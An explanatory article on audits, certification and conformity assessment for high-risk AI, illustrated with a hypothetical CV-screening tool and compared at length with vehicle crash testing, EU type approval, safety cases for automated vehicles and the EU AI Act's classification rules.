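# Pre-Deployment Audits and Conformity Assessment for High-Risk AI, Compared with Vehicle Crash Testing

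## What audits, certification and conformity assessment are

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to sort job applications, match faces, look for welfare fraud and read medical scans. A pre-deployment audit is a structured examination of such a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria before anyone relies on the system for real decisions. It is one form of conformity assessment, the product regulators' term for showing that a product, process or system meets specified requirements. Makers of cars and medical devices have worked under such regimes for decades, but the regimes for AI are new and the law is still changing.

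Suppose a firm has built a tool to screen CVs and is about to sell it to employers. The tool scores each CV against the job advertisement, and the employer interviews the highest-scoring applicants. The firm is the *provider* because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. An employer that uses the tool is a *deployer*. Such tools can go badly wrong. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

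Before the first employer uses the tool, someone could test whether high scores go to capable candidates and whether the tool rejects good applicants from one group more often than from another. Someone could also check whether the firm would notice and correct a fault, or whether recruiters will treat the score as advice or as a final decision. Applicants cannot do any of these checks themselves, although they bear much of the harm from a mistake.

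### The terms, applied to the CV tool

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two bodies that write international technical standards. They all start from a specified requirement, which is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. A laboratory can measure whether a tool's rejection rates for qualified women and qualified men lie within two percentage points of each other, but a requirement that "the tool must be fair" leaves nearly everything to the assessor's judgement.

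*Testing* means determining a characteristic of the tool by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might run 5,000 CVs through it and count the errors. *Inspection* means examining the tool itself and judging, partly from professional experience, whether it conforms. An inspector might open the version that the firm intends to ship and check that it keeps logs and lets a recruiter overrule a score. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, points out that an inspection's finding generally holds only for the items examined or the batch they came from. For software, that means one version. *Auditing* means collecting relevant information and evaluating it objectively against requirements fixed in advance. An auditor would read the CV firm's records, talk to its engineers, perhaps use the laboratory's results, and report how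 far the firm or the tool meets the requirements.

*Certification* is a further step, in which an independent body reviews the evidence and issues a statement that the tool fulfils the requirements. When the firm makes that statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. In *accreditation*, an accreditation body attests that the certifier is competent and impartial. An employer who reads "independently audited" on the firm's website learns little, because the auditor may have reported that the tool was poor. *Auditing large language models* (2023), a proposal for auditing the kind of AI behind chatbots, also distinguishes certification from auditing, on the grounds that certification needs predefined standards and institutions that protect the integrity of the process.

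Even a real certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe, when the standard covers the cord but not the heating element. A certificate for the CV firm's information security would likewise be irrelevant to an employer worried about unfair rejections.

AI researchers use "audit" more loosely than ISO/IEC do. *Auditing large language models* distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a system with set rules, from risk audits, which are open-ended searches for things that could go wrong. It argues for both because standards for language models barely existed at the time, so an auditor who checked only compliance would miss a great deal.

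### Who checks, and when

A *first-party* assessment is one that the provider carries out itself. ISO/IEC also count an outside body, such as a consultant, as first party if it acts for the provider and under its control. A *second party* has an interest in the product as a user, such as an employer deciding whether to buy it. To help with such checks, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a list of questions for organisations to ask the sellers of AI recruitment tools (ICO, 2024). ISO/IEC also give regulators as an example of second parties, because they represent consumers and the public. A *third party* is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product, so the term does not cover every outsider.

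The provider's own staff have the most access, but they work for a company that wants to release the product. *Auditing large language models* lists collusion as a risk of internal audits, along with managers who ignore unwelcome findings. External auditors are more credible but often lack access to the training data or the development process. Carnahan and Phelps write that a maker's own declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where there are good penalties and ways to remove bad products from the market. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act classes employment as a high-risk use but has providers of employment systems assess themselves. By Carnahan and Phelps's criteria, whether self-assessment suits these systems depends heavily on the penalties.

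A check before release can stop a bad tool before it rejects anyone, while the firm can still change the design, but the assessor can only cover conditions that somebody thought of. Checking the tool in use covers its actual applicants and recruiters, though its errors will already have harmed some of them. ISO/IEC use the word *surveillance* for repeated checks that keep a statement of conformity valid. *Post-market monitoring* is the provider's own collection and review of evidence once the product is in use.

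How long a check stays valid depends on the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most capable AI developers, warns that an assessment at a single moment can quickly become outdated. For example, in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told fourteen large language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They used pairs of CVs, as field studies of racial discrimination do, with 24,024 paired postings for each model. The direction of the bias reversed between generations of models. A provider that replaced only the language model in its CV tool could therefore reverse last year's finding.

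### Organisation, model and application

An auditor can examine three different things, which *Auditing large language models* treats as separate audits with separate evidence.

An audit can examine the organisation, including its procedures, who is responsible for what, and its quality management system, which is its documented way of designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products. Auditors rely mostly on documents and interviews, and they report weaknesses, usually to the firm's management. The audits behind the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) were largely of this kind. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the regulator's staff reviewed policies, design documents and system specifications at firms that had agreed to take part, and interviewed their technical staff. They made 296 recommendations, of which the firms accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. Some firms lacked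 accuracy testing. Others had monitored bias by guessing applicants' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from only a name, and the ICO judged such guesses too inaccurate for the purpose. Someone who saw only the bias figures would not have known they were based on guesses. But these methods are better for finding out whether a firm measures its errors than for finding out how many errors its tool makes.

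For that, an auditor has to examine the model, the trained software that turns a CV into a score. The evidence consists of measurements of accuracy, error rates and robustness, which is how well the model copes with unusual or altered inputs. For example, the auditor can check whether the score changes when a CV is reworded but its content stays the same. The auditor can also study the training data for gaps, such as too few older applicants.

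The application is the model as used in a particular setting, including its effects on people. A scoring model might work well for nursing jobs but badly for warehouse jobs, and a poor ranking will do less damage if the employer interviews forty people than if it interviews four. Evidence comes from logs of who got an interview, trials in a realistic setting, and talking to recruiters and applicants. *Auditing large language models* places discrimination mainly at this level, because what counts as unjust depends on context and jurisdiction.

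Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, instead sort checks by target (data, model, processes, final product) and by whether they are controls or tests. Confirming that a recruiter can override a hiring tool's score is a control, while measuring whether the tool is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence is a test. An assessment made up only of controls can describe the firm's safeguards well without showing how often the tool is wrong.

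Access also affects what an auditor can do. With *query access*, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *Full access* also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal parameters, and often its code and training data. Query access is often enough for studying an application, but it does not let auditors detect every fault.

### False positives, false negatives and groups

Suppose the CV tool either advances or rejects each applicant, and we know which applicants are qualified. A *false positive* is an unqualified applicant whom the tool advances, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it advances. A *false negative* is a qualified applicant whom the tool rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants it rejects. The figures below are invented.

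| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 400 | 200 |
| False negatives | 40 | 60 |
| False positives | 60 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 40 of 400 = 10% | 60 of 200 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 60 of 600 = 10% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% |

The provider could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for both groups. Yet a qualified person in group B is three times as likely to lose the chance of an interview as a qualified person in group A. This disparity would not be apparent from the shares of groups A and B that were advanced, which are 42% and 18%, close to the 40% and 20% that a perfect tool would have advanced.

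Lowering the score that an applicant needs would reduce false negatives but increase false positives. Calculation can't determine how far to lower it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, call this a question about values and give the example of a hypothetical tool for detecting child abuse, where a false positive may break up a family that could have recovered and a false negative may leave a child injured or dead. In hiring, a false positive takes up an hour of the employer's time for an interview, while a false negative harms the applicant who is wrongly rejected.

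The hard part of the calculation is deciding who belongs in the row marked "qualified", because real CVs aren't labelled that way and past hiring decisions carry the biases of the people who made them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by generating CVs that exactly met the stated requirements of 186 job advertisements. They then made stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications and weaker ones by removing required ones, so that one candidate in each pair had all the other's qualifications and more. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signals of race and gender, where the right response is to decline to choose.

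The test covered nine language models, the newest from 2025. Larger and newer models did better, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs. Many of the nine could not do so consistently, and models did not reliably decline to choose when candidates were equally qualified. These cases are also easier than real shortlists, which require weighing one person's experience against another's degree. Castleman and colleagues describe a high score on their test as necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity.

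### Where algorithmic audits come from

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers fictitious applications that were equivalent except for a name such as Emily or Lakisha. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to software. They set out five designs, from reading the code to recruiting volunteers or paid users as testers. They doubted that reading the code would reveal much, because a complex program contains no explicit instruction to discriminate and the harm may appear only when the code runs on particular data. Outsiders mostly conducted such studies after the software was released. Raji and colleagues proposed a framework for companies to audit their own systems before launch. It has five stages: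 scoping the audit's aims and the system's likely harms, mapping the people and components involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on the results, which can include a decision to abandon the product. These auditors lack independence because they are employees of the firm they audit.

### The comparison with crash tests

People who want stricter checks on AI often point to cars. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists cars, aircraft and food among the sectors that often face more rigorous independent scrutiny than AI does, and says that in many cases this oversight began only after major disasters. In a crash test, a laboratory runs a car into a barrier and measures the forces on dummies. The test has a fixed procedure that another laboratory can repeat and a result that buyers can compare across car models, both of which AI audits mostly lack.

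The comparison also raises the harder question of whether passing the test predicts safety in use. In ISO/IEC terms, *verification* confirms that a claim about past results is true, for instance that the tool made the right decision on 90% of the test CVs. *Validation* confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, for instance that the tool will do about as well for a hospital hiring nurses next spring. There is some reason to expect a car's test results to hold on the road, because metal folds by the same physics there as in the laboratory, although no laboratory can stage every kind of crash. There is less reason to expect this of the CV tool, because the applicants, jobs, recruiters and software version may all have changed since the test.

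Road crashes also leave records, so researchers can compare test results with what later happened to drivers. An employer that uses a hiring tool learns how the people it hired performed, but almost never how the people the tool rejected would have performed.

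## Crash tests and the approval of vehicles

People who want "crash tests for AI" may mean any of three regimes. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own models meet the safety standards, and the regulator tests some cars afterwards. In the European Union, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it sells a new model. Rating programmes such as Euro NCAP crash cars that are already legal to sell and publish scores for buyers, but they don't decide whether a car can be sold. The firm with the CV tool would have very different obligations under each regime.

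### Who decides that a car may be sold

The US uses *self-certification*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, and the maker attaches a label to every car certifying that it complies. NHTSA does not approve the design. It buys some new cars from dealers and pays laboratories to test them. If a car fails, the agency can order a recall and seek a fine. It tests only some models each year, so the system depends on makers fearing a recall enough to test their own cars properly.

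Makers can run the same tests in advance because NHTSA publishes them. Its laboratory procedure for frontal crashes, *TP-208 Occupant Crash Protection*, covers details such as how to seat each type of dummy and how to check the recording equipment. Makers also have a legal reason to keep good records. Under some of the airbag rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 571.208* (2016), a faulty vehicle does not count as non-compliant if its maker proves that it had no reason to know of the fault while exercising due care, which a maker that had skipped the tests would struggle to do.

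The EU uses *type approval*. A manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state. A technical service (a testing organisation that the authority has designated and the manufacturer usually pays) then runs or witnesses tests on a vehicle that represents the type. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that all other member states must accept. The manufacturer can then build any number of cars of that type, and the authority periodically checks that cars leaving the factory still match the one it approved.

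Many of the technical requirements come from the United Nations. Under a 1958 agreement, the participating countries write common vehicle regulations and recognise each other's approvals. The main EU law on type approval, Regulation 2018/858, incorporates these UN regulations (European Commission, 2025). Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries, but a lax authority in one country can let a bad car into all of them.

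In ISO/IEC's terms, the American maker issues a first-party declaration, while the European maker obtains a third-party attestation. The US also has independent testing, but it comes later than in Europe and uses a car from a dealer's lot rather than one the maker supplied for the test.

The rating programmes put pressure on carmakers because a bad rating is embarrassing and can hurt sales. NHTSA runs one that awards up to five stars. Euro NCAP, which governments, motoring clubs and insurers support, also awards up to five stars in Europe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A car with a poor rating is still legal, but ratings can distinguish between cars that all pass the legal test. IIHS can also introduce a new test without a change in the law.

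### A frontal test, step by step

US frontal crash tests follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, which limits the forces and accelerations on dummies in test crashes. In one of its many tests, a car with belted dummies in both front seats hits a flat, rigid barrier head-on at up to 56 km/h (35 mph). NHTSA uses the same speed and kind of barrier for its frontal star rating.

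Crash testing starts with the dummy, a measuring instrument that needs calibration. The standard adult model, the Hybrid III, represents a man 1.75 metres tall who weighs 78 kilograms. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Hybrid III Test Dummy* includes a test that bends the neck forward. A reference plane on the dummy must rotate 64 to 78 degrees, and must reach that angle between 57 and 64 milliseconds after the start. If two laboratories used dummies whose necks differed in stiffness, they could get different results from identical cars.

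Technicians then seat the dummies in the prescribed position, fasten the belts and tow the car into the barrier. The front of the car crumples in about a tenth of a second. Accelerometers in each dummy's head record how sharply it slows down, and other sensors record the compression of the chest and the loads on the neck and thighs. Each measurement has its own limit. For example, the male dummy's chest may not compress by more than 63 millimetres. The car has to stay within all of the limits, so a good result for the head can't offset too much compression of the chest.

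For the head, the standard uses the *head injury criterion*, or HIC:

$$\text{HIC}_{15}=\max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\},\qquad t_2-t_1\le 0.015\text{ s}$$

Here *a(t)* is the acceleration of the head at time *t*, in multiples of gravity (*g*), and *t₁* and *t₂* are the start and end of an interval, in seconds. The expression in square brackets is the average acceleration over that interval. We raise the average to the power 2.5 and multiply by the length of the interval. A computer repeats this for every interval of up to 15 milliseconds and keeps the highest value. The legal limit for the adult dummies is 700.

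Suppose a head undergoes 40 *g*, then 90 *g*, then 50 *g*, for 5 milliseconds each. (These numbers are invented, and a real trace is a jagged curve.) The worst 5 milliseconds give 0.005 × 90^2.5, or about 384. The full 15 milliseconds average 60 *g* and give 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418. No other stretch gives more, so the HIC is 418 and the car passes. If every acceleration were a third higher, the average would be 80 *g* and the HIC would be about 859, which fails. The score roughly doubles because acceleration is raised to the power of 2.5. Biomechanics researchers chose that exponent because a short, violent blow does more damage than a long, gentle one.

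Because the limit for the head injury criterion (HIC) is set at 700, nobody has to decide whether a HIC of 859 is "reasonable". People made judgements earlier, when they chose that limit, the crash speed, the barrier and the size of the dummy.

### Whether ratings predict deaths

Test scores are hard to compare with deaths in real crashes. Cautious people may buy highly rated cars, and heavy cars protect their occupants better in a collision with a lighter car, whatever their rating. A simple count of deaths in five-star and two-star cars would not separate these effects from the differences that the test measures.

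One solution is to study collisions between two cars. When cars of equal weight meet head-on, both change speed by about the same amount, so if one driver dies and the other survives, crash severity can't explain the difference. Charles Kahane (1994) of NHTSA used this design in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, studying nearly 400 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts. After adjustment for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, the driver of a car with a good score had a 20 to 25% lower risk of death, on average, than the driver of an equally heavy car with a poor score.

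Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) compared Euro NCAP ratings with injuries in Swedish police records of two-car crashes. The risk of fatal injury was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points either way. The risk of injury of any severity was only 10% lower. This may be because the tests simulate severe crashes, while most injuries happen in milder ones.

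The side-impact ratings have perhaps the strongest results. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund (2011) estimated the share of drivers in left-side crashes who died, using US data from 2000 to 2009. After controlling for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, they found that the risk of death was 49% lower in cars rated marginal than in cars rated poor, 64% lower in cars rated acceptable and 70% lower in cars rated good. All of these cars had side airbags that protected the head and torso, so the ratings gave buyers information beyond the list of equipment.

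Not all the evidence is favourable. Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton (2007) compared Euro NCAP's scores for each part of the body with injuries in detailed British crash investigations from 1996 to 2005. Injuries were associated with belt use, crash speed and the relative weight of the cars, but mostly not with the scores, except those for the pelvis, thighs and knees in frontal crashes. Much of the favourable evidence also came from people connected with the rating programmes, so it is not independent. Kahane worked for NHTSA, Teoh and Lund worked for IIHS, and Tingvall had chaired Euro NCAP.

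Still, the favourable studies cover different countries and use different tests and methods, and a plausible mechanism links the tests to the deaths. Mueller, an IIHS engineer, writes that Canada limits head acceleration in its crash tests to ensure that cars have airbags to keep the driver's head off the steering wheel. She also cites a finding that side airbags with head protection cut the odds of dying in a side crash by 37%. Good ratings probably go with fewer deaths, by an amount that varies a lot with the kind of crash.

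### Building cars to the test

Makers know exactly which tests their cars will face, but the tests can change. In 2012, IIHS introduced a *small-overlap* test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h (40 mph) with only the outer 25% of its width, on the driver's side. IIHS added the test because many frontal crashes involve only the outer edge of the car, for instance when it clips a tree or a pole, and the main energy-absorbing structures sit further in.

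The first cars rated in the new test were eleven midsize luxury and near-luxury models. Such cars did well in the older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. In the new test, only two were rated good, one acceptable, and the other eight marginal or poor. In some cars, the front wheel was pushed back into the driver's footwell, or the dummy's head slid off the side of the airbag.

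Automakers responded by strengthening their vehicles' structure. In 2016, IIHS took seven small SUVs with good small-overlap ratings and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one performed well enough for a good rating. Some makers had strengthened the side that IIHS tested and done less for the other. IIHS started rating the passenger side the following year.

The original improvement still has value, because drivers are in the car on every trip and many passenger seats are empty. But a later IIHS study estimated that drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating had only about a 12% lower risk of death in frontal crashes than drivers of cars with a poor one. That is far less than the 70% reduction for side impacts, perhaps because small-overlap crashes are only a fraction of frontal crashes and the cars in the comparison had already improved in response to older tests.

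A test can also miss a danger if the dummy rarely hits the surface that causes it. NHTSA (1995) credited Standard 208 with helping to save thousands of lives a year. It also pointed out in the same notice that the dummy in the frontal test rarely struck the pillar beside the windscreen or the frame above it. The test therefore gave manufacturers little reason to pad those surfaces, although people hit their heads on them in real crashes.

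The HIC uses only the head's linear acceleration and leaves out rotation, which can injure the brain without a hard blow to the skull. Regulators are still working on this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a UN working group on protecting a wider range of occupants met in Tokyo in November 2026 and named three priorities for frontal crashes: brain injuries, the protection of people in rear seats, and "submarining", in which an occupant slides under the lap belt.

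### Whose body the dummy represents

For decades, crash tests used a driver dummy the size of an average man. Early US airbags had to protect a man of that size even if he wore no seat belt, so they had to be powerful. Some of them killed children and small women who sat close to them in low-speed crashes. In May 2000, NHTSA issued a rule requiring airbags that posed less risk to small women and young children, and added new dummies and tests to check this.

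The small female dummy now used in US frontal tests represents a woman about 1.5 metres tall who weighs 49 kilograms, smaller than roughly 95% of American women. Its designers mostly scaled it down from the male version, so it represents a short person's size better than it represents the ways women differ from men, such as the shape of the pelvis and the strength of the neck.

Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall (2011) studied US crashes from 1998 to 2008 and found that belted female drivers had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted male drivers in comparable crashes. Brumbelow and Jermakian of IIHS later found that women more often drove smaller, lighter cars, and that the gap narrowed considerably between men and women in similar cars and crashes. Women still suffered more leg injuries in these comparisons.

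The gap in deaths has also shrunk. Noh and colleagues (2022) at NHTSA estimated that, in the same physical impact, a woman was about 18% more likely than a man to die in a car from model years 1960 to 2009 and about 6% more likely in one from 2010 to 2020. Better belts and airbags evidently helped women even though engineers developed them with imperfect dummies. A better female dummy may therefore save fewer lives than one would expect from the 47% figure, though it could still greatly reduce nonfatal injuries.

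In November 2025, the US Department of Transportation published the design of the THOR-05F, a small crash-test dummy based on female anatomy. NHTSA still had to complete further rules before it could use the dummy in legal tests or star ratings. Europe is considering a different female dummy, the EvaRID, for rear impacts, where whiplash is the main concern. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its head and neck moved more than the male dummy's in the same seats, and that it generally had higher values on a measure of neck injury. Euro NCAP's board expects to decide by early 2027 whether to introduce the EvaRID, which is unlikely to happen before 2029.

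### The diesel scandal and the reform of 2018

The makers who strengthened one side of their SUVs had stayed within the rules, but Volkswagen broke them. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had sold diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory emissions test, so that the cars passed it but polluted far more on the road. Europe requires approval before sale for both crash safety and emissions, while the US requires it only for emissions. Authorities in both places had approved the cars. Outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven on the road.

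The EU answered with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. It keeps approval before sale and adds checks afterwards, which the US already had for crash safety. Member states must test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market, about one for every 40,000 new registrations the year before. The regulation also lets the European Commission test cars itself, order recalls across the EU, fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle and review the work of national authorities. Emissions approval now includes driving on real roads, and the Commission has introduced a standard template for the declarations that makers give about it.

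### A car that drives itself

A barrier test shows how well a car protects people during a crash. In an automated car, the software's driving can also cause or prevent the crash. Assessors need to know how the software handles situations such as a cyclist at dusk, a police officer directing traffic, or a mattress on the road, and no list of such situations is complete.

Test driving is not a practical way to show, before launch, that an automated car is as safe as human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far the car would have to drive. US drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an automated car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be e^(−1.09*n*/100,000,000). This chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so the car would have to drive that far without a death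 to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. After a major software update, it would be unclear how many of those miles still counted as evidence.

Regulators have therefore turned to the *safety case*. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The maker writes the argument, and an assessor looks for flaws in it.

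The EU has had an approval procedure for self-driving vehicles since 2022, under vehicle law rather than the AI Act's own assessment procedures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a defined area, along a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. For example, a company that wants approval for a robotaxi in one district of a city must first state its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. These include the streets, the hours, the light and the amount of rain. The car must recognise when it is about to leave these conditions and then bring itself to a safe stop.

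The company then has to argue that the robotaxi is free of "unreasonable risk". Under the regulation, this means that the overall risk to passengers and other road users must not be higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and comparable situations. The company chooses its own numerical targets, based where possible on accident data and the performance of careful human drivers.

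The company has to show that the robotaxi does not increase risk overall or in any scenario that matters for safety. A car that prevented many rear-end collisions but hit more cyclists than human drivers do would fail, even if it saved lives on balance. Without this rule, an applicant could hide a serious weakness behind a good overall result, much as 90% accuracy for both groups hid the CV tool's treatment of qualified people in group B.

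The scenarios come in three kinds. Some cover ordinary traffic, such as a car ahead that brakes or a pedestrian at a crossing. Others cover critical situations, such as a sudden obstacle or low sun that blinds the cameras. The rest involve a failure inside the car. For each kind, the company has to explain how it chose the scenarios, how it tested them and how uncertain the results are.

### What the assessor does with the safety case

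The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, reads the documents and makes spot checks to see whether the argument is logical and whether the company built what it described. The company can keep its most confidential analyses but must let the assessors inspect them, for instance at its engineering offices. This gives the assessors much more access than an outsider who can only query an AI model. The assessors must also be competent in the main engineering standards for vehicle safety.

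A separate audit covers the company's *safety management system*, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, releasing, monitoring and correcting the software. The company must show that its staff follow these procedures, that it has suitable arrangements with its suppliers, and that it undergoes regular independent internal audits, for example every two years. If it passes, it receives a certificate that lasts for at most three years. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not fix at once, and the company may then also lose the vehicle's approval.

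The authority also tests selected functions on a track and checks the car's general behaviour on real roads. The lane-keeping test, for instance, lasts at least five minutes, uses both a car and a motorcycle as targets, and includes a lead vehicle that swerves and another vehicle driving close alongside. Assessors feed false signals into individual components to see how the car responds to a fault.

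The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, and it can add scenarios not on the regulation's list. This should make it harder to design a car just to pass the test, since the maker can't know the exact values in advance. Simulation can help with situations too dangerous or awkward to stage, but the maker must show that its simulator agrees with physical tests, and the authority may not grant approval on simulation alone.

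However, these tests cover a tiny part of the situations the car will meet. For everything else the authority relies on the maker's argument, and much depends on how well a few assessors can judge software that the maker's engineers have worked on for years. A car that passes gets no score, so buyers can't compare safety cases as they can compare HIC values or star ratings, and researchers can't test whether better safety cases go with fewer deaths.

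The tests are again more like crash tests when the conditions are narrow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must not hit anything in its path. Testers take the smallest object the system is supposed to detect and place it in up to eight kinds of spot, such as behind a curve or near the top of a ramp. The authority sets the criteria for passing.

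The EU had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) lifts this cap for a first use, valet parking, by adding it to the rules for vehicles in unlimited production. The cap remained for other uses, where it limits the harm if an assessor has missed something.

### Reporting after approval

Because there is little evidence before launch, the regulation requires a good deal afterwards. The car records events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures, along with the software version running at the time. After a collision while the system is driving, the maker must notify the authorities without delay if someone needs medical assistance, an airbag went off or the damage exceeds a threshold.

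The maker has one month to report other serious problems that it needs to fix, such as the system operating outside its design domain or failing to reach a safe stop. Once a year it also reports totals per hour or per kilometre, and must show that the car's safety on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before launch. Carmakers don't have to do this after an ordinary barrier test. The yearly report lets the authority check whether its original assessment was valid, though the check depends on data that the maker collects and prepares.

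The United Nations has now taken the same approach. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the requirements include an audited safety management system, credible test environments, continuous monitoring and a data recorder, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

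The forum adopted two texts because its members regulate vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as those in the EU. The companion text, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), has similar content but falls under a separate agreement that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the US. Those countries still have to write it into their own law.

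The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. They have six months to respond, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month.

Some of the content is still unsettled. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among the "other road users" that automated cars must take into account. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. But some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive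 validation of the technology. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts were still revising the guidance on how to interpret the rules. Until they finish, two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the same safety case is good enough.

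## How the EU AI Act assesses high-risk systems

The EU requires an authority's approval before a carmaker can sell a new model. For most high-risk AI systems, it relies on the provider's own assessment, much as the US does for crash safety. Under the AI Act, the firm with the CV tool will check its own product, declare that it complies and start selling. Outside assessors are required only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside assessment.

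These rules do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026, because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the CV tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Accounts written before the amendment give earlier dates.

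Systems already on the market on those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A firm that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using that version without ever assessing it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways for a system to become high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text.

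One way an AI system can count as high-risk is by being a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or by being such a product itself. The relevant law must also require a third-party assessment of the product. The list includes laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and cars. Software that looks for tumours in scans can itself be a medical device, while software that stops a lift door from closing on someone is a safety component.

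The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" because legislators thought the old definition could cover too much. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, so software that groups a lift's passengers to shorten their wait is normally outside the rules. Such AI still counts if its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A provider relying on the narrower definition therefore has to consider both what its software is for and how it could fail.

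The other way a system can count as high-risk is through its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including welfare benefits and credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications", which is what the CV tool does.

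Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions, which are easiest to see with hiring software:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a recruiter's letter.
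- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a recruiter's departures from their usual practice, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically, for instance on their likely performance at work. The CV tool almost certainly does this, because it scores each applicant. Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't exempt the tool either. According to a summary on Mondaq, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

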